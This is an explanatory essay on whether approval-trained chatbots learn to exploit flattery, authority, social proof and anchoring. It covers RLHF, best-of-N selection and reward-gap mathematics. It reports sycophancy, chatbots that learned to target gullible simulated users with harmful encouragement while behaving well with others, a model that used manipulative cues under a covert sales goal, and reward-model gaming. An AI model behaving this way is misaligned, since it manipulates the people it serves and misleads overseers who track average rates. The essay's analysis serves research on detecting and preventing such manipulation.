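# Do Optimized Chatbots Learn to Exploit Specific Cognitive Biases Without Being Trained To?

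## How chatbots are trained on approval and engagement

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Before releasing a model, companies train it further on judgments of its answers, often by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Some companies also use data on which replies customers mark with a thumbs up, how long they stay, and whether they come back.

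People prefer some answers for good reasons, such as accuracy, and others for worse ones. A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge or choose by something other than merit. Cues can trigger many of these biases. A cue is a feature of a message, such as praise or a citation, that can sway people regardless of the quality of the content. If cues win approval, training on approval might teach a chatbot to produce them even though nobody at the company asked for that. The question is whether this happens with four biases: the liking for flattery, deference to authority, social proof and anchoring.

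Chatbots have so many users that even a slight influence on each person's judgment would add up. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, that count may include some people more than once, through separate accounts or browser cookies.

### From predicting text to earning approval

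In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token a little more probable. After many repetitions, the model can produce most kinds of writing that people produce, including encyclopedia entries, computer code, sales copy, fan mail and customer testimonials.

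A model that predicts web text well can still be a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the remedy that most later chatbots built on, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They started from GPT-3, which was a text predictor of this kind.

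OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts (the messages users send), and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking is a compact way to collect paired comparisons, because four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

The raters' comparisons were used to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. The reward model is itself a language model, altered to output a single number instead of words. It is trained to score the preferred answer in each comparison above the rejected one. The difference between two scores predicts how raters will split. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead predicts that about 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead predicts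 about 88%. These predictions come from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that turns paired comparisons into scores and is still widely used for reward models.

In the work by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as one could hope, given how much the raters differed among themselves. Two raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The models predicted the choices of raters whose comparisons they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other raters 70% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer the rater chose, not why. If raters picked the longer answer more often, a reward model would learn to give longer answers higher scores, whether the raters valued the extra detail or were merely impressed by the length.

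The last step does not involve human raters. The chatbot receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this step. Each round ended after one answer, so nothing later in the conversation or in the user's life could affect the score.

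A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it learned from, so a chatbot trained to raise its score tends to drift towards strange text that scores well but reads badly. To limit this drift, developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the chatbot's choice of words departs from that of the starting model, which is the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. Developers choose how much weight to give the penalty. The heavier it is, the closer the chatbot stays to the starting model and the less it can move towards whatever scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of chatbots that endorse users' mistaken beliefs, treats this weight as a way to adjust optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes answers towards high scores.

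The method caught on because it worked. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved chatbot's answers and training a new reward model on them.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes a later variant called direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preferred and rejected answers. This is simpler, but the chatbot still learns from people's choices. All of these methods are forms of approval optimization, which means training a chatbot to score well on human ratings or on a model that predicts them. Some training after the first stage doesn't depend on approval.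 For computer code or a formal proof, a program can check whether the answer is right, regardless of whether anyone likes it.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection is a cruder way to use a reward model, and it is easier to reason about. The starting model generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This needs no further training. Increasing N adds optimization pressure and makes the selected answer more extreme.

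Suppose that one in ten of the starting model's answers contains a joke, and that the reward model scores every joke above every plain answer. A single draw produces a joke 10% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of four draws (best of 4) produces one 34% of the time, the chance that at least one of the four contains a joke. Best of 16 produces one 81% of the time. Selection has made jokes common without anyone teaching the model about humour, but this would not have worked if the starting model never joked.

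Developers also build best-of-N into training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at Meta that used heart reactions from users as one of its rewards. The project drew four answers at a time and used the selected answer to update the chatbot. Repeating this makes the features of the selected answers more common in the next round.

### Who gives the feedback

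So far the judge has been a paid rater, but a score can come from at least four sources. They differ in what the judge knows and how long the score takes to arrive.

| Source | What the judgment rests on | When it arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paid raters | Someone else's prompt, several answers side by side, written guidelines | On reading, before anyone acts on the answer |
| AI judges | The prompt, the answers, written principles | Almost at once |
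| Users' reactions | The user's own question, usually one answer, the user's knowledge of the situation | Soon after reading, if at all |
| Users' behaviour | No stated judgment, only logs of messages, visits or payments | From the next message to weeks later |

Paid raters work under supervision. Ouyang and colleagues hired raters who had passed a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and let them ask questions in a shared chat room. Such instructions affect the reward considerably. The researchers told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The raters' main handicap is that they are not the users. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so raters had to guess what a stranger wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that the guesses might be wrong. Raters also never learn how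 well an answer served the user, such as whether a cover letter led to an interview.

Developers can replace some of this labour with a language model that judges answers. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and the revised answers become training data. In a later stage, a model chooses the better of two answers, as a human rater would. This is cheap and fast, but the outcome depends heavily on how good the principles are, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* notes. It may not remove human biases, because a judge trained on human text and ratings may have absorbed the raters' tastes along with their standards.

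Users' reactions come from the people the answers are for. Han and colleagues argue for using them on that ground, since trained annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. A user knows what the question meant and perhaps whether the tone was right, but has no guidelines, usually no second answer to compare, and no duty to check anything. Few users react at all. At Meta, about one message in a thousand received a heart. OpenAI has said that an April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. In a statement from that month, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company called such feedback short-term and contrasted it with how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Someone who asks for investment advice, for example, can rate the answer immediately, though the investment may take years to go wrong.

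Behavioural signals require no extra effort from the user. Han and colleagues suggest that a developer could use whether the user continues the conversation or returns the next day. A purchase, such as a paid subscription, could in principle also serve as a signal. These signals can capture later effects than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating does, but the longer the delay, the harder it is to tell which answer led to the behaviour. A person who returns on Tuesday may have read fifty answers on Monday, and may be back only because they have an exam on Wednesday. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as user retention can be much harder to model. Behavioural signals are also ambiguous, since a long conversation can come from an absorbing discussion or from a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding the question.

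User behaviour can shape a chatbot even when it isn't used to train it. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small share of users and compares it with the existing model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If the company releases the version that people use more, it has selected for use, much as best-of-N selects for score. Engagement optimization includes both training and selecting a system to increase use, such as clicks, conversation length or return visits.

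A company's business target is less directly tied to how its models are trained. In *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Constantin (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December 2026 to treat near-term revenue as the most important metric, replacing weekly users. Such a memo may influence which projects go ahead, but it is not evidence that any model is rewarded for revenue.

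### The four biases

Flattery works on most people, including many who notice it. A customer may buy a jacket because the shop assistant says it suits him, even though he knows she earns a commission. In the classic study, *Ingratiation* (1964), the social psychologist Edward Jones examined how people make themselves liked by those who have something to give. Their tactics included compliments and agreeing with the other person's opinions, which is why research on chatbots tends to treat praise and agreement together as sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or praising the user more than the facts or merits support.

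Deference to authority is the readiness to believe or obey someone who appears to be an expert or to be in charge. A patient who would question a neighbour's advice about a dose accepts it from a stranger in a white coat. In the most famous demonstration, Stanley Milgram's "Behavioral Study of Obedience" (1963), 26 of 40 participants followed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest level. An older experiment by Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) is closer to what a chatbot could do. Students read identical articles attributed to trusted or distrusted sources, and more of them moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source. Deferring to experts is usually sensible because they usually know more, but it becomes a bias when people respond to signs of expertise that is missing. These signs, called authority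 cues, include citations, jargon and a confident tone, and they can raise trust whether or not it is earned.

Social proof is the tendency to follow what others are said to do or believe. For example, most people choosing between two unfamiliar restaurants walk into the full one. Robert Cialdini popularized the term in *Influence* (1984), but the classic experiments are Solomon Asch's, published from 1951 onwards. Asch gave people the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group secretly working with him had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about a third of their answers. Asch's participants had the group in front of them, whereas a chatbot that writes "most people choose the middle plan" only describes what a group does, and the description may be invented.

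Anchoring is the pull of a first number or option on later judgments. A coat at $200 looks like a bargain beside a crossed-out price of $400, even if nobody ever paid $400 for it. An anchor, unlike a compliment, can work without changing what people think of the person who supplied it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in "Judgment under Uncertainty" (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked what percentage of United Nations countries were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

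## What it means to exploit a bias without being trained to

A chatbot can use each of these biases to win approval without giving a better answer. It exploits a bias when it uses a cue because the cue sways people more than it should, and people judge or choose worse as a result.

"Without being trained to" means that nobody chose the cue as a goal, even though training would still produce the behaviour. If a company told its raters to favour answers that compliment the user, it would be training its chatbot to flatter. But if the raters simply liked compliments and the reward model learned this preference, the same flattery would appear without anyone having asked for it. In an intermediate case, a company may tell raters to prefer a friendly tone and end up with a chatbot that praises bad poems. The praise still meets the definition because the company chose only the friendly tone as a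 goal.

### Inherited, amplified or targeted

The weakest version of the claim is that chatbots inherit cues from human writing. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish this imitation from manipulation that a system learns through feedback. A model that has learned to predict sales copy can write "our most popular plan" before anyone has rated its answers.

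A stronger version is that optimization makes the chatbot use the cue more than the starting model did. If a chatbot flatters people no more than the starting model did, approval optimization did not cause the flattery.

The strongest version is targeting, or using a cue mainly on the users most susceptible to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. In one set of therapy-like conversations, some users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbots learned to identify these users and behaved well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way. Real users may differ from simulated ones, but the experiment shows that training can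 produce targeting without anyone planning it.

An average rate can hide the targeting of susceptible users. Suppose a starting model flatters 5% of all users. After training, it flatters all of the 2% of users who are susceptible and only 1% of the rest. The overall rate falls to about 3%, and a developer watching that number would conclude the problem was shrinking.

### Five premises and how to test them

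The argument that optimization leads chatbots to exploit a bias has five premises, which have to hold for each cue separately:

1. People respond to the cue beyond its worth.
2. The training score carries that response.
3. The starting model already produces the cue often enough for training to reward it.
4. Optimization raises the cue's use.
5. The extra use worsens people's judgments or choices by their own standards.

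Testing premise 1 requires an experiment that varies the cue and keeps the content fixed, as Hovland and Weiss did when they attributed identical articles to trusted and distrusted sources. People can respond to a cue without being biased. Suppose answers with citations are correct 80% of the time and answers without them 70%. Readers are then right to trust the cited answers somewhat more. Only trust beyond what the difference in accuracy justifies is a bias, and if readers show none, premise 1 fails.

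The simplest measure for premise 2 is the reward gap, which is the average score of answers with a cue minus the average score of answers without it. This gap can mislead. Answers with citations, for example, may also be more thorough, and their higher scores may come from the thoroughness. To avoid this problem, researchers can add or remove only the cue in a single answer and score both versions. If the difference is close to zero or negative over many such pairs, the premise fails for that cue and that score. This could happen with flattery if raters follow guidelines against it, even if they enjoy flattery as much as anyone else.

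Researchers can check premise 3 by sampling the starting model many times and counting how many answers contain the cue. The count matters because best-of-N selection raises the use of a rare cue only slightly. If one answer in a thousand contains the cue, rather than one in ten as with the jokes, picking the best of four raises its use to just 0.4%, and the best of 16 to 1.6%. Repeated rounds of training can build on such small gains, but not on a cue that never appears. The count also depends on the prompt, since claims about what most customers choose may be common in answers about phone plans and absent from answers about chemistry.

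Testing premise 4 calls for comparing the starting model's answers with the trained chatbot's answers to the same prompts. Comparing two companies' chatbots is much weaker evidence, since they differ in many other ways. Even if the cue becomes more common after training, the cause may be something else, such as longer answers. If training doubles the length of answers, it may double the number of compliments per answer without making the text any more flattering. The best check is to train a second copy of the starting model on the same score with the preference for the cue removed. If the cue becomes equally common in both copies, the preference didn't cause the increase. Evidence that the cue becomes more common as optimization pressure grows would further support the premise.

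Premise 5 is the hardest to test, although it is also the easiest to assume. A test has to randomly assign people to answers with more or less of the cue, then measure how well they judge or choose. Some tasks have a right answer to compare with. In others, researchers have to ask people what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, or asking them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They acknowledge that this doesn't avoid value judgments entirely, and that platforms' interests may conflict with the wishes their users state. A comparison group is essential because people also change their minds without a chatbot. If users recognize the extra praise as flattery and discount it, premise 4 can hold while premise 5 fails.

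### Persuasion, reflection and quirks of the score

Training on approval also amplifies behavior that nobody should object to, such as rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, with transparent goals. It succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's scrutiny. A chatbot that talks a user out of a loan by adding up the interest is using rational persuasion, even if the answer also earned a high score.

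People may also want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. The relevant preference is the one the person holds on reflection, which may differ from what they reward in the moment. For example, someone may give a thumbs up to a response that praises their business plan, but say, if asked, that they would rather have heard about the plan's flaw.

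A chatbot can score highly without exploiting a human bias. For example, a reward model might happen to favour a stock phrase that no rater likes, and the chatbot would learn to repeat it. To check, researchers can show the high-scoring answers to fresh raters. If the raters don't prefer them, the chatbot has exploited a fault in the reward model. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong because authoritative language fools raters into approving of the answers. If so, the models are exploiting a human bias, and fresh raters would prefer those answers too.

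### Manipulation and harm

Carroll and colleagues characterize manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. To find incentives, they recommend causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's actions affect its reward. If a path from action to reward runs through a person's beliefs or feelings, the system has an incentive to influence them. When a chatbot trains on users' reactions, the path is direct, because users click on answers that please them. With a fixed reward model, the path is less direct, because the score reflects only what pleased raters in the past. An incentive doesn't prove that the behaviour occurs, since the system may never discover it, for instance because training is too short. Premises 2 and 4 therefore need separate evidence.

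Many definitions of manipulation rely on covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation, because people who know about the influence and accept it are being persuaded. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, points out that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss and still count as manipulation in ordinary speech. Flattery can be just as open, so a definition that required covertness would miss the most obvious candidate among the four biases. It is better to record whether users notice a cue without making covertness part of the definition.

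Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They distinguish two harms. Process harm is the attempt's failure to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves, and they hold that manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes the person's beliefs or behaviour against their interests. The researchers therefore measured how often a model used manipulative cues separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed, and they found that the frequency of cues did not reliably predict the amount of change.

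Premise 5 concerns outcome harm. Someone who thinks process harm is bad enough could stop at premise 4, at least for cues that bypass people's reasoning. This view has some merit, since a user flattered into choosing a sensible pension plan might still resent how it happened. But if every increase in a cue counted as harm, we would have to call a chatbot harmful for becoming more polite, as well as for talking people out of their savings.

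### Whether manipulation requires intent

Many philosophers treat manipulation as intentional. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, gives an example of why intention seems to matter. Alice has spent her evening looking at photos of friends at parties and feels dissatisfied with her life. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing of this, asks her to a concert, and in her anxious mood she says yes. Brandon has benefited from her state of mind, but it would be odd to say that he manipulated her.

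Now suppose a social media algorithm shows Alice an ad for the concert at that moment because it has learned that people like her tend to click on one then. This looks worse than Brandon's message, but it is hard to say who intended it. Graff finds problems with attributing the intention to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions of their own, the employees may not have foreseen the effect, and ascribing intentions to an algorithm is highly controversial.

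Some philosophers argue that manipulation requires less than a full intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. In Michael Klenk's account, manipulation depends on a lack of concern for whether the influence gives people reasons. A company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings and never checked for flattery might fit either description.

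Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean only that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They want to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a single manipulative answer that a system stumbles on while trying things at random. They think a definition of manipulation without intent would be too broad, but they also see a problem with including it, because there is no agreed way to measure intent.

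European Union law leans towards not requiring intent. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulative techniques can cover a system that manipulates people without any human intending it. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that learns to game reinforcement learning from human feedback. The guidelines exclude "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban also applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, so it does not cover a chatbot that merely overpraises poems. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*.

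Under the definition above, a chatbot exploits a bias if it uses a cue more because the cue works on people, whether or not it intends to. Graff discusses a similar proposal by Pepp and colleagues, who hold that a behaviour can be manipulation only if its tendency to influence others partly explains why it occurs. Graff objects that nobody can usually explain the outputs of a complex learning algorithm, and prefers to ask whether a company predictably put people's autonomy at risk when it could have refrained. The objection is strong for a single reply but weaker for rates of behaviour, which researchers can explain by experiment. If praise becomes more common when the score favours praise, but not when researchers remove that preference, then the preference explains the increase, even if no one can say why the chatbot praised a particular user.

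### Four test cases

Telling a user that "most customers choose this" can be exploitative even when it is true. Carroll and colleagues note that someone can manipulate a traveller into not boarding a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. Whether popularity is good evidence depends on how it came about. If most customers compared the plans and had needs like the user's, their choice is worth knowing, but it tells the user very little if they took the plan because the website had preselected it. The sentence becomes exploitative when it sways people as strongly in the second case as in the first, and training has made it more common for that reason. An experiment could test the sentence's influence by telling some users how the other customers came to choose the plan.

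A citation that supports its claim lets readers check the claim, so it is reasonable for them to trust it more. Even a large increase in accurate citations after training would therefore be an improvement, as long as readers didn't trust them more than they deserve. But if raters rewarded citations without opening them, relevant and irrelevant sources would score equally, and training would not teach the chatbot to prefer the relevant ones.

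Suppose a chatbot uses a warm tone with a user whose father has just died. Warmth isn't an argument, and it may well affect how the user feels about the chatbot. But non-rational influence is often innocent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions dressing up for an interview as an example. Sympathy suits the situation, and most grieving people would want it on reflection. So premises 2, 3 and 4 may all hold, but the behaviour is not exploitation, because the user is no worse off. That would change if the same warmth made the user readier to accept bad advice, such as selling the family house within a week.

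A business that uses a chatbot, known as the operator, may instruct it to make sales. If the instructions also say to claim that only two rooms are left, the operator chose that cue deliberately. More often, the operator may ask only for sales. Akbulut and colleagues studied a similar arrangement, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro received a covert goal but no direction to use manipulative cues, and it used them in some replies anyway. This is evidence of what a finished model does with a goal, but not of whether optimization made the cues more common. To find out, researchers would have to give the same sales instructions to the model as it was before optimization. If it used the cues just as often, the likelier explanation would be the operator's goal combined with what the model had learned from human sales talk.

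## How bias in human feedback changes a chatbot's behaviour

Comparing a trained chatbot with its starting model can show that a cue has become more common, but not why. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training on human preferences makes a feature of a chatbot's answers more common. They studied agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, but their core results hold for any feature an answer either has or lacks, such as praise, a citation or a claim about what most customers choose. The results connect premises 2, 3 and 4: how strongly the score favours a cue, how often the starting model produces it, and how much more common it becomes.

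### The training objective and its solution

For a single prompt, RLHF with its penalty for departing from the starting model looks for the set of probabilities over possible answers that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average score − (1/β) × departure from the starting model

The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is calculated by dividing each answer's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results over the answers that the trained chatbot gives. It is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as the chatbot relies more on answers that used to be rare. The symbol β (beta) stands for optimization pressure, and a high β makes the penalty light.

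If training could set every answer's probability freely, there would be exactly one best solution:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Here e is about 2.718, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight is e^(β × score). If one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 at pressure 1 and 148 at pressure 5. An answer that the starting model would never give still has a probability of zero, whatever its score.

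Shapira and colleagues derive an exact rule for cues from this solution. The change in a cue's frequency equals the covariance between the cue and the weight among the starting model's answers, divided by Z. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. A cue therefore spreads exactly when answers that contain it have a higher average weight than answers that don't. The rule is easier to use with odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9):

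new odds = old odds × (average weight with the cue / average weight without it)

At low pressure, the weight is close to 1 + β × score, and the change in the cue's frequency is roughly

β × reward gap × p × (1 − p)

where p is the cue's frequency in the starting model's answers. Under weak pressure, then, the cue spreads if the reward gap is positive and recedes if it is negative. The product p × (1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when half of the answers contain the cue, and is only about 0.001 when one in a thousand does. This is good news for some factual questions. If the starting model is sure of the right answer whatever the user believes, it almost never agrees with the mistake, and training has very little to amplify.

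### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer the answer with a cue, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the scores differ by ln(1.5), about 0.405.

Only comparisons between an answer with the cue and an answer without it can create a reward gap. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap equals the average log-odds over these mixed pairs if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has learned from unlimited data. More data would only make the reward model reproduce the raters' judgments more closely, including their weaknesses.

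Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute does not help either. If raters prefer answers that endorse whatever the user believes, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly whichever side the user takes, whether they think a vaccine is poison or that it cures everything.

### A worked example

Suppose that raters prefer an answer with a cue to an otherwise similar answer without it 60% of the time. Suppose also that the cue adds 0.405 to the score of any answer, and that answers with the cue are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. The ratio of average weights is then e^(β × 0.405), or 1.5^β. At a pressure of β = 5, the odds of the cue rise about 7.6-fold.

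A fairly mild preference raises a cue's use from 10% of answers to about 46%, but a cue that starts in 0.1% of answers reaches only about 0.75%. The table also shows what happens if developers repeat the training, starting each round with the chatbot from the previous one.

| Starting frequency | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 46% | 86% | 98% |
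| 1% | 7% | 37% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 0.75% | 5.5% | 30% |

According to a derivation in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), repeated rounds have the same effect as a single round with a proportionally lighter penalty, so three rounds at pressure 5 are equivalent to one round at pressure 15. This holds only while the gap stays the same. The gap may change if developers collect new comparisons for each round, because raters may have tired of the cue or come to expect it.

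A cue's starting frequency matters as much as its appeal, so a mild preference among raters for something the starting model does constantly can change a chatbot more than a strong preference for something it hardly ever does. Raters would have to prefer the cue that begins at 0.1% about 79% of the time, instead of 60%, for it to reach 46% in one round. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a study of how the starting model shapes later training, lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among its main ideas.

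### Cases where the average misleads

In practice, the reward gap between flattering and plain answers varies from pair to pair, so a chatbot can fail to learn what raters usually prefer. Suppose the flattering answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs. In the tenth, it endorses something dangerous and loses 99% of the time. Flattering answers still win 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the reward gap favours plain answers and weak optimisation pressure makes flattery rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers can win almost any share of comparisons short of 100% and still have a negative gap, if their rare losses are lopsided enough.

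This protection is weak, however, and in the example it disappears once the pressure exceeds about 0.1. Stronger training removes the dangerous flattery but keeps the rest. At pressure 5, the odds of flattery rise about 6.8-fold, almost as much as with a constant gap.

Rare, very high scores can also reverse the result. The following numbers fit a case of this kind constructed by Shapira and colleagues. Every flattering answer scores 1. Nine in ten plain answers score 0, and the tenth, a brilliant one, scores 3. Flattering answers therefore have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If 10% of the starting model's answers are flattering, training at pressure 0.5 raises that share to 12%. Training at pressure 2 lowers it to 2%, because each brilliant plain answer then has a weight of about 403, against 7 for a flattering one.

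The reversal can also go the other way. A few flattering answers with very high scores could cause training to spread flattery, even if flattering answers score worse on average. A developer who measures only the average gap before training may therefore wrongly predict whether flattery will increase or decrease. Checking the highest-scoring answers as well would be safer, since they matter most under strong optimization pressure.

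Raters' choices also may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Under the formula, the log-odds of preferring A to C must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. But a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then no set of scores reproduces their choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the best-fitting scores favour correction.

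The argument can tolerate some misfit. If both the raters' actual preferences and the reward model's predictions lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of three percentage points on mixed pairs can reduce the gap by at most 0.33. A bias of 0.405 would survive that, but it is no longer guaranteed to survive an average error of four points.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, which describes the procedure itself and so doesn't assume idealized training. The change in a cue's frequency is N times the covariance between the cue and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For best of 16, U^(N−1) is about 0.2 for an answer at the 90th percentile and about 0.00003 for one at the 50th. As N grows, the cue's frequency after selection depends almost entirely on how common it is among the highest-scoring answers.

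Picking the best of N answers depends only on their rank, so the margin by which an answer beats the others makes no difference, and no answer's probability can rise more than N-fold. But the effect on flattery can still reverse as N grows. In the example with brilliant plain answers, picking the best of four raises flattery from 10% to 26%, while picking the best of 64 cuts it to 0.2%, because 64 draws almost always include a brilliant answer.

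### Evidence from real training runs

The formula for RLHF assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested a closely related rule on small language models during actual reinforcement learning. Under this rule, the change in a trait's average over one training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which that step multiplies each answer's probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average trait in a population.

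The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt had four options and included a hint that another person had suggested one of them. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint on test questions. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time (random guessing would achieve 25%), wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change, with an average final error below 0.033 in every condition.

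A chatbot can become more deferential even if it isn't rewarded for deference itself, as long as deferring often leads to correct answers. Other cues can also become more common because they accompany something that is rewarded, as citations may accompany thoroughness, even if no rater cares about the cues themselves. An increase in a cue is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot is exploiting a bias.

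Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as a way to account for changes rather than predict them, since it requires the model from both before and after each step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of bias in the feedback in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Their questions were designed to elicit 29 cognitive biases, and each had one biased and one unbiased answer. They labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times out of four, to imitate raters who often show the bias. Before training, a language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. After the researchers trained a reward model on these labels and the language model on the reward, it chose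 the unbiased answer about 1.7% of the time, even though a quarter of the labels had favoured it. When the labels were evenly split, the figure after training was 47.9%.

As the theory predicts, a consistent bias in the labels became a near-total bias in the model's behaviour, while unbiased labels changed it little. The labels were artificial and the model only had to pick between two letters, so the experiment shows what training does with a bias, but it doesn't measure how biased human raters are.

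### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three openly available reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. The models had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. The researchers took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added either a hesitant wrong guess from the user or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer, such as "Are you sure?" In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the researchers compared the average scores of the two groups.

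Answers that agreed with the user scored higher than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not solve the problem, and it was slightly higher for prompts that challenged the chatbot's first answer. On the remaining 60 to 70% of prompts, the reward models scored the truthful correction higher, so the theory predicts that weak optimization against them would make a chatbot correct users more often.

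The researchers tested this prediction with best-of-N. They divided the prompts by the direction of the gap, sampled N answers to each from a different model, and picked the highest-scoring one. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. This is stronger evidence than a general rise in sycophancy would have been, because the gap correctly predicted the direction of the change in both groups. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. That is compatible with most prompts having a negative gap, because the minority with a positive gap can outweigh them if its gaps are larger or if the starting model agrees with the user's mistake more often on those prompts.

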